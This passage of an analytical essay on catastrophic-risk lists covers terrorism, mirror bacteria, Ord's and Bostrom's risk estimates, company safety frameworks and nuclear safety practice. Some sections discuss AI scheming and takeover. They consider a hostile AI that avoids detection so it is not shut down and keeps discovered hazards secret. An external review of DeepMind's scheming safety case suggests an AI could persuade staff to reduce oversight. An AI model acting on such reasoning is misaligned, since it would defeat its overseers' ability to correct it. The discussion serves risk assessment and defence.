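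The attacker's aim probably matters even more. Most terrorist groups want attention or political concessions, and an attack that kills two people can bring them attention. Nobody can cause extinction with car bombs, so an attacker with that aim couldn't just repeat what has worked before. The 0.2% figure therefore reflects what people choose when ordinary weapons suit their purposes. Aum is only one group, but it wanted an apocalypse, and it sought unconventional weapons almost at once.

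An AI might share some of this caution. If people caught an AI preparing an attack, they could switch it off or retrain it, so it would have a strong reason to prefer methods that were sure to work. This could make an AI more patient than Aum, and so more dangerous, but it could also rule out plans that need a lot of testing.

The categories of terrorist attack barely changed in half a century, as people who trust in lists can point out. Terrorists shot people, bombed them, took them hostage and occasionally tried to poison them. Even Israel and Ukraine, with far greater resources, used explosives and drones. But the plans kept surprising everyone, and having "hijacking" on a list did not help the victims of September 11, so people who distrust lists also have a point. The stable categories helped defenders only where one measure worked against everything in a category, as strong cockpit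 doors do against most hijackers. No comparable measure exists against explosives hidden in things people trust.

The categories may also be stable only for terrorists. Scientists working for governments have added new ones, such as nuclear weapons in 1945, and an AI that could do original research might be more like those scientists than like al-Qaeda. But the American project that built the first atomic bombs employed more than 100,000 people and needed enormous factories, so an enemy who knew what to look for could have found many signs of it. In all these cases, too, both the attackers and the defenders were human. If nobody has found a method outside the familiar categories, that could be because few exist or because people tend to think of the same things.

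Defenders could also learn from a new method after it first succeeded. On September 11, this took little more than an hour. Passengers on the fourth plane heard by phone what had happened to the others, realised that these hijackers did not want to bargain, and attacked them. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania, well short of Washington. People could learn from a mass-casualty event in the same way, but the survivors of an AI takeover might be unable to use what they learned.

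## Mirror bacteria and the openness of hazard lists

The September 11 hijackers used a method that several people had already described. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, are a harder test of hazard lists, because until recently almost nobody had taken the danger seriously. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had previously hoped to make a mirror bacterium, warned that such bacteria could threaten much of life on Earth.

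### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. Living things mostly use one version: their DNA has right-handed building blocks and their proteins have left-handed ones. The two versions can behave very differently in the body because molecules there often have to fit together, and a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one version and caraway in the other.

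A mirror bacterium would have the reversed version of every such molecule. Ordinary bacteria couldn't evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and this change would have to happen all at once. So animals, plants and viruses have never encountered mirror bacteria.

In their *Science* paper *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that several natural defences would probably work badly or not at all against mirror bacteria.

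| Defence | How it stops ordinary bacteria | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Immune sensors | They bind to molecules that are typical of microbes | The reversed molecules may not fit them |
| Antibodies | The body cuts up a microbe's proteins, and the pieces help to trigger antibodies | Mirror proteins are hard to cut up |
| Viruses that attack bacteria | They make the bacterium copy them | A mirror bacterium couldn't read their genes |
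| Predators such as amoebae | They eat and digest bacteria | Their enzymes may not break down mirror molecules |

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. DeMarco reports in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who helped write the warning, compares this to children born without certain immune defences, who die young even with antibiotics. Plants also have immune sensors, and Jonathan Jones, another of the 38, told The New York Times (2024) that essentially all of these sensors would fail to detect mirror bacteria.

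Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria could find enough food, both in the environment and inside possible hosts. Most food would have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. The bacteria might grow slowly and still spread. Viruses and predators kill ordinary bacteria about as fast as they multiply, so a slower bacterium that almost nothing killed could outgrow the ordinary ones. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and call their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

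### From research goal to warning

People had noticed the danger long before 2024. In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, two chemists at Purdue University pointed out in a short letter to *Science* that normal life could not attack an escaped mirror organism. In 2010 Wired's *Building a parallel universe* gave "a new ice age" as the worst case. But Relman told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that biologists didn't examine the risk seriously because a whole mirror microbe seemed so far off.

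In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold research for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourite ideas. The bacteria might produce long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, and building one would teach biologists a lot about how cells work. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, later said that "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". The foundation awarded nearly $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

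Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Chemists didn't know how much progress biologists had made on synthetic cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. So most of the facts that showed the project was dangerous were available in 2019, but no one person knew them all.

A different group, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), was looking for dangers. It had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone there suggested mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity. Esvelt became worried, and in February 2022 he described the problem to Relman over dinner, hoping to be told he was wrong. Relman then asked leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists to find a flaw in the argument.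 None could, and each learned something new from it.

By late 2023 a larger group was trying systematically to disprove the danger. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, in which the body has to detect the bacteria before it makes antibodies. Glass became convinced of the danger in early 2024.

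The group published its article in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to pay for such work. According to DeMarco, everyone originally funded to develop mirror life was among the 38 authors. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the group's work, and critics could reasonably ask whether a funder looking for catastrophes was likely to find one. But Glass and several others were arguing against their own research goals, which makes their warning more credible.

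### The response up to late 2026

UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The World Health Organization has acknowledged that the issue is urgent, according to Zadeh. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already built several basic parts of a mirror organism, and that further progress could let more people try to build a whole one (BBC Science Focus, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

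None of this amounts to an enforceable ban. Alta Charo, a legal scholar, made this point about the UNESCO proposal at a workshop in September 2025. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Participants disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be and said that important evidence was missing, including how the immune system would respond and whether the cells would survive outdoors. One participant thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk, while another wanted scientists to agree in advance on milestones at which to stop.

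In RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger is sufficient reason to act now, and that prevention has to succeed before the first organism exists because it might be impossible to contain afterwards. They want the United States to promise not to make one even if it suspects that another country is trying, and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a race. They treat medicines and other countermeasures as a limited backup.

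Researchers are also looking for ways to detect mirror life, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that detection may now be possible. A good test would help inspectors and might reveal an accident early. But if Kalra and colleagues are right about containment, by the time a test found the bacteria in a river, it would probably be too late to contain them.

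The restraint seems to have worked so far. Scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life. Useful research on mirror molecules continues, and much of the remaining disagreement is about that research.

### The scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked for a decade towards a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror one could produce mirror proteins for medicine. Zhu says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and wants people to distinguish studying mirror molecules from creating mirror life. A broad moratorium on early research could delay useful drugs to prevent something that may never be possible.

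Adamala and colleagues also want research on mirror molecules to continue, so they and Zhu mainly disagree about where to stop. Glass thinks a mirror ribosome would considerably shorten the 10 to 30 years that experts usually estimate, but Zhu sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group of 38, explained in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the medical case for making whole mirror bacteria is weaker because chemists can now make mirror molecules in other ways.

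Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones for food, and ranks it "about position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. Even so, the National Academies' proceedings credit Ellington with suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible red line. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because those drugs don't depend on handedness.

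Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, so the evidence on immunity is mixed. Scientists can safely test more mirror molecules, but these tests can't show how a living population would behave in a body or a forest. Settling the matter would require building mirror bacteria, which Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. Perrin's and Ellington's objections seem strong enough to rule out confidence that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, but not strong enough to show that building them would be safe.

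### A new hazard in an old category

A mirror bacterium that infected people would fall under "pathogen", which hazard lists already included. But defenders had prepared for pathogens that the immune system can learn to recognise, and vaccines work by teaching it to do so. Adamala and colleagues think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but that nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

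The case also weakens the reassurance that RAND's extinction study drew from communities isolating themselves. Isolation works best against diseases that people catch from each other. If the warnings are right, it would help much less against a bacterium that lived in soil and water and also killed crops.

Mirror bacteria also offer some support to people who trust in chokepoints, because this hazard seems to have them, at least for now. Making a mirror bacterium would currently take rare skills and a lot of money. DeMarco gives an estimate of about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years, while the Congressional Research Service reports that doing it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Adamala and colleagues propose preventing anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins, and considering a system to monitor purchases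 of their building blocks. But nobody was guarding these chokepoints, because nobody had a reason to until they understood the hazard. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service was still asking how existing rules, such as those for screening orders of synthetic DNA, would apply.

People found the problem by reasoning about it, years before anyone could build mirror bacteria. This is good evidence against the view that defenders can learn only from disasters. But thirty-two years passed between the Purdue letter and a thorough analysis, and biologists spent some of that time planning to build mirror bacteria. The delay did no harm because the technology was developing slowly. If AI greatly speeds up biology, the same delay could be fatal.

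The search was also easier than a search for an enemy's plan would be. Everyone involved was willing to share what they knew, and the researchers who wanted to make mirror bacteria stopped when they understood the risk. A hostile AI that noticed such a possibility would keep quiet. It might also notice sooner, because much of the difficulty was that chemists, synthetic biologists and immunologists hadn't read each other's work, and an AI can read all of it. But defenders could use AI in the same way, and they would have the advantage that they could ask the specialists.

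It is hard to tell from one success how often people find such gaps. If there were ten hazards like this and scientists had found one, we would not know about the other nine. People can also list things that don't belong. Charo told the National Academies workshop that the US government's 2016 worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments called it a technology to watch, and then stopped mentioning it.

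### Leaving room for the unforeseen

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have written two of the best-known lists of threats to humanity's future. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed 11 ways the world could end suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. They included nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered biological agent. The seventh was "something unforeseen", which he placed above asteroids and natural diseases because he considered it foolish to be confident that we had already thought of every serious risk.

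In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each risk would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He uses the term for extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
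| Other known human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord gave unforeseen risks their own line because earlier scientists would have failed to foresee so many. Scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones in the book, including nuclear weapons, which arrived only 15 years later. Ord saw no sign that people were discovering or creating new risks more slowly than before. The estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is over 30 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, but it is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

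Neither list has an entry for mirror bacteria, although the Purdue letter appeared ten years before the first and 28 years before the second. By November 2026, mirror bacteria were on at least one such list. DocCheck's *In Deckung, Spiegelkeim!* (2026) reports that *The Lancet* had recently named them among the greatest threats to humanity. The two older lists also lack separate entries for several other dangers that people now discuss, such as a deliberate release of the potent industrial gases that RAND studied. Most of these would fit under one of the old headings. Bostrom's list includes runaway global warming, and a separate part of the paper covers a repressive world government, which could result from an AI-enabled coup. The broad headings have lasted well, as they did for terrorism, but a defender who read them in 2002 would have learned nothing about guarding chemical plants or mirror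 genes.

This makes it unclear how Ord's figures should change when scientists discover a new hazard. Suppose we gave mirror bacteria a 1 in 300 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If they had belonged to the unforeseen risks, we could subtract that chance from his estimate for those risks, which would fall from 3.3% to 3%. But if they already counted as an engineered pandemic, the estimate for unforeseen risks should stay the same. The discovery is also evidence that lists miss serious hazards, which might be a reason to raise the estimate for those still missing. I don't think we can balance these effects precisely, but one discovery clearly shouldn't reduce the allowance for unforeseen risks by much.

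### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect further surprises. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop a determined individual, no one can reliably make countries cooperate, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

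Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in today's money. We now know that a bomb needs materials that are very hard to make, but physicists in the 1930s couldn't have been sure of this before they did the research. If they had discovered an easy method, any small group could have destroyed a city. It is therefore partly luck that guarding uranium and plutonium keeps us safe, and research in another field might uncover an easy way to cause similar destruction.

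The physicist Michael Nielsen calls such simple and ungovernable methods "recipes for ruin". His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a hot enough spark might set the whole planet alight. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then any of them could do it. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be in great danger without any sign of it.

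One reply is that if nature allowed easy catastrophes, they would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that somebody who understands the subject can find what chance would miss, which is similar to Yudkowsky's point about the rare messages that make a program misbehave. For example, evolution has apparently never produced mirror bacteria in billions of years, and perhaps couldn't, but chemists and biologists might be able to make them within a few decades.

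Nielsen treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. He contrasts it with a "friendly world hypothesis", on which capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. Past experience can't easily decide between them, because we would see a long run of harmless discoveries in a friendly world, and also in a vulnerable one before the catastrophic discovery was made. Whether a recipe for catastrophe works also depends on the surroundings as well as on physics. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because all known life has the same handedness, and fire is less dangerous in a city with a good fire brigade. Defenders may therefore be able to make some recipes harmless without knowing exactly what they are.

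Bostrom thinks that a vulnerable world would need much stronger policing and global government, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. Nielsen considers this remedy extreme and hopes for others. Scientists have held back from making mirror bacteria without such measures, mainly by persuading each other and their funders. This was possible because very few groups could have tried. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.1%. If the method becomes cheap enough for ten million people, we should expect about ten who would, and persuading everyone else would not stop them.

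## How assessors check a list for gaps

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks was a judgement about how much a list had left out. Psychologists have tested how well people make such judgements, using lists of reasons a car might not start.

### The missing branches

In an experiment published in 1978 and described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

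Of the 148 students, 93 saw the whole diagram, 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned all of them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have moved their whole share into "all other problems". The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

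| Who saw the shortened diagram | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students shifted most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. On the first shortened diagram, they blamed the battery for 43% of failures instead of 26%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the way to the right answer and the students given the same diagram moved only 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half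 of what was missing.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. If lists of AI risks affect people the same way, leaving a danger off the list makes the total danger look smaller.

Researchers disagree about why people miss gaps in a list. One explanation is that people don't think of problems that nothing reminds them of. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found good evidence for this, but also found that unclear headings make the error worse. For example, someone given a list of car faults with no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem.

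Another explanation, from *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), is that people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches they are shown and then don't adjust enough. On this account, "other" starts at 14% when there are six named branches and at 25% when there are three, whatever the branches are. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested a closely related effect on 603 Americans. According to FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, they called the result a mostly successful replication, with weaker effects than in the original.

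In a survey that offered researchers five AI risk scenarios and "other", the median for "other" was 20%. An equal split among the six answers would have given each 17%, so the 20% may reflect the layout of the question as much as the researchers' knowledge.

Expertise reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The 2005 paper found it even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose job is to help others assess probabilities. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that knowledgeable people did better but still didn't adjust fully. In another experiment in that paper, people who had to think of more causes of failure gave "other" a lower share than those who had to think of fewer. Thinking of many causes was hard, and the people asked for more seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few remained. A team that brainstorms AI risks until it runs out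 of ideas could easily make the same mistake.

### What companies and the EU look for

The lists that matter most in practice are the ones that companies use to decide what to test. They differ quite a lot.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of danger. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well go into separate "Research Categories". Requiring dangers to be measurable is sensible for a company that has to set thresholds, but it keeps the least understood dangers out of the tracked categories.

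The framework does affect decisions about the dangers it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

Anthropic has revised its list more often. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version in under five months. In May, Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. It also publishes assessments of its models under this policy. The first, *Risk Report*, concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", so Anthropic doesn't claim that it is complete.

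The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that every signatory must assess. It also requires signatories to use a structured process to look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

| List | Risks it names | What happens to other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | OpenAI studies some of them, including AI that copies itself or deliberately fails tests |
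| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | The company concentrates on the risks it considers most salient |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Misuse; AI that speeds up AI research; misalignment | Mistakes and structural risks are outside the framework |
| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Companies have to look for them |

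DeepMind's list omits mistakes and structural risks, two of the four areas of danger its own researchers describe. Its framework also has no category for combinations of dangers, such as a criminal using an AI that has harmful aims of its own.

Outside pressure can lengthen a company's list of risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit the EU code and a new Californian law. The new document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older framework. But OpenAI still treats the older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

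*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covered risk identification, which includes sorting known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how each could lead to harm. The median score for this group was 16%, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to find unknown risks.

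These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more than it promises. California's law gives companies a reason to promise little, since the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promises to search for unknown risks could be fined for failing to do so, and it can avoid that fine by not making the promise.

Companies also do most of the checking themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of the reports.

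### Six outsiders and a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of that argument.

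The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise used published material. They began by reading the case separately and writing down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other.

DeepMind's argument had two parts:

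1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both *stealth* as good as the best humans' and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and of where and how people are using it.
2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The first part treats two abilities as chokepoints, steps that every route to severe harm must include. If some route needs only one of them, or neither, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

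DeepMind based the requirement for stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled at hiding. The reviewers found no worked examples or case studies behind this, and looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without hiding anything. They chose two:

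- **CrowdStrike.** On July 19, 2024, this security company distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more.
- **Knight Capital.** On August 1, 2012, this American trading firm installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

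In both cases a single bad change got past the usual checks and reached a system where it could do enormous damage. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The Knight Capital case doesn't meet that definition, because the company lost less than $500 million and nobody died. The CrowdStrike case does seem to meet it, although the estimate the reviewers cite is a range that goes up to £2.3 billion. One good counter-example is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

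It is less clear that the example refutes what DeepMind needed to show, because neither company had an adversary inside it. A hostile AI would need some stealth to make a deliberate fault look like an honest mistake. The CrowdStrike case shows that this may take much less skill than the best humans have, but not how much less.

The two sides may also have meant different things by "severe". In another paper, DeepMind's researchers describe severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and leave the exact threshold to society. Most people would probably not count a computer outage as one, however expensive. The reviewers found a route to a billion-dollar accident, which is much less harmful than a takeover or a mass-casualty event.

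Some of their other objections don't depend on where the threshold is. An AI with little situational awareness could learn what it needs from the documents people give it. An AI that is bad at hiding might persuade staff to reduce their oversight, or act openly with their approval. The last possibility is close to how Agent-5 gains power in *AI 2027*.

The reviewers also modelled the whole system in which Gemini might work, dividing it into 11 components, including the people who set its tasks, its memory, its tools and the software that monitors it. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in real use.

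To DeepMind's credit, it had published its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the faults, and had already listed several of them, such as the possibility that an AI could act too fast for people to follow. The reviewers were deliberately one-sided and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI contributed to both this review and the scoring of the 12 frameworks, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

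Still, six part-time outsiders with little access found important problems, many of them on first reading. This suggests that other companies' arguments contain gaps that a few months of work would reveal. But the review came too late to help much with this model. DeepMind had expected its case to cover immediate successors for about four months, and the review appeared 11 months after the case did.

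### What nuclear analysts do about the remainder

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have worked on this problem for half a century. They divide what could go wrong into events they have analysed, events they know they have left out, and events nobody has thought of.

The first group includes broken pipes, failed pumps, power cuts, fires and earthquakes. Analysts estimate how often each happens, mostly from operating records, and work out which other failures would have to follow for the reactor's core to melt.

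Sabotage is the best-known deliberate omission. Records of past failures are little help in predicting what an attacker who can choose when and where to strike will do, so analysts usually leave sabotage out of the calculation. Regulators instead describe the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their numbers and weapons. The nuclear industry's risk figures mostly exclude intelligent opponents, which makes them a poor model for AI risk in one important way.

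American regulators don't ask for the probability of events nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick had suggested assigning a probability to an "other" category, but a single omitted event can add more risk than everything in the calculation. Suppose a reactor has five emergency cooling systems, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. But if the analysts have overlooked a kind of fire that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling all five at once, the true risk is about a million times higher than they calculated.

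The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, but their control cables ran close together. In 1975, according to Slovic and colleagues, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

The official Reactor Safety Study came out later that year. A government review committee concluded that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The committee blamed poor data and poor statistics, but Slovic and colleagues also identify a psychological cause. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. The study's analysts had set their ranges using the method that produces this overconfidence.

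Regulators therefore deal with the remainder by requiring *safety margins*, which make each part stronger than the calculated minimum, and several layers of protection in case one fails. A thick containment building, for example, holds in radioactive material whatever caused the accident. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and part of the core melted, but the building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

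Safety margins can be too small, and one event can defeat several layers of protection. The owners of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had listed tsunamis as a hazard, but the one that struck in 2011 was more than twice as high as they had planned for. It flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

AI developers can set margins too, for instance by stopping when a model reaches half the score they consider dangerous. But this protects people only from the danger the test measures, so a stricter limit on a biology test doesn't help if a model is dangerous for some other reason. A reactor's containment building also works against causes that nobody has listed. The closest equivalent for AI would be a measure that limits what a model can do whatever its goal, such as restricting the equipment it controls.

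### Testing the people who search

Assessors can sometimes estimate how many gaps they have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. Software engineers have adapted this method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it separately.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 gaps in a list of AI risks, another finds 15, and they have 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps, so we might guess that the second reviewer's 15 are about half of all the gaps, which makes about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five would remain. If all 15 of the second reviewer's gaps had been among the first reviewer's 20, we would estimate that none remain.

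This works only if the reviewers search independently and every gap is about equally easy to find. Two people with the same training tend to notice the same things, which makes the estimate too low. In 2019 a second panel of synthetic biologists would probably have agreed with the first that mirror bacteria were a promising project. An immunologist would have been more useful. For the same reason, a panel checking a list of AI risks should include people from outside AI companies, such as soldiers, bankers and plant pathologists.

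Assessors can also adapt the car experiment to test the reviewers. They remove ten known dangers from a list and ask the reviewers what is missing. If the reviewers restore only three, their failure to find other gaps is very weak evidence that there are none. If they restore nine, they are good at finding dangers of that sort, and their failure to find more is fairly good evidence that the list isn't missing similar ones.

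Either method can show that a list is incomplete, since one confirmed gap is enough, but neither can show that it is complete. Somebody must already know about the dangers removed for the test, and a danger that neither reviewer can identify doesn't affect how much their findings overlap.

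## Whether hardening the known chokepoints is enough

Nobody can show that a list of dangers is complete, but defenders can still *harden* the chokepoints they know about, which means making them more difficult for any attacker to exploit. A DNA supplier can do this by screening its orders, and a power company can do it by taking its control systems off the internet. People disagree about how much danger would remain if everyone did this well.

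### The exchange over "AI 2027"

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the ending of the AI 2027 scenario underestimates how well people could defend themselves. In the scenario, scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet when the AI attacks with biological weapons in 2030, people defend themselves about as well as they could in 2025. Buterin asks what would happen if both sides had the new technology. He does take the danger seriously, and in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%.

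Buterin starts with disease. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that let people learn within hours that they have caught it might cut the spread another threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system another 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so these measures would bring the number down to about one or fewer, too few for an outbreak to grow. Buterin also expects routine genetic sequencing to detect a quietly spreading pathogen before it reached everyone. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install the lamps and filters.

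Buterin expects software security to favour the defender eventually, because a developer with a superintelligent bug-finder can run it before releasing a program, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same tool to find. If 100 million superintelligent copies of an AI couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he would doubt that superintelligence was as powerful as the scenario assumes. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them about manipulation. It could help even if it were a little less intelligent than the persuader. Politicians, civil servants and programmers could have one first, since getting one to everybody would take too long.

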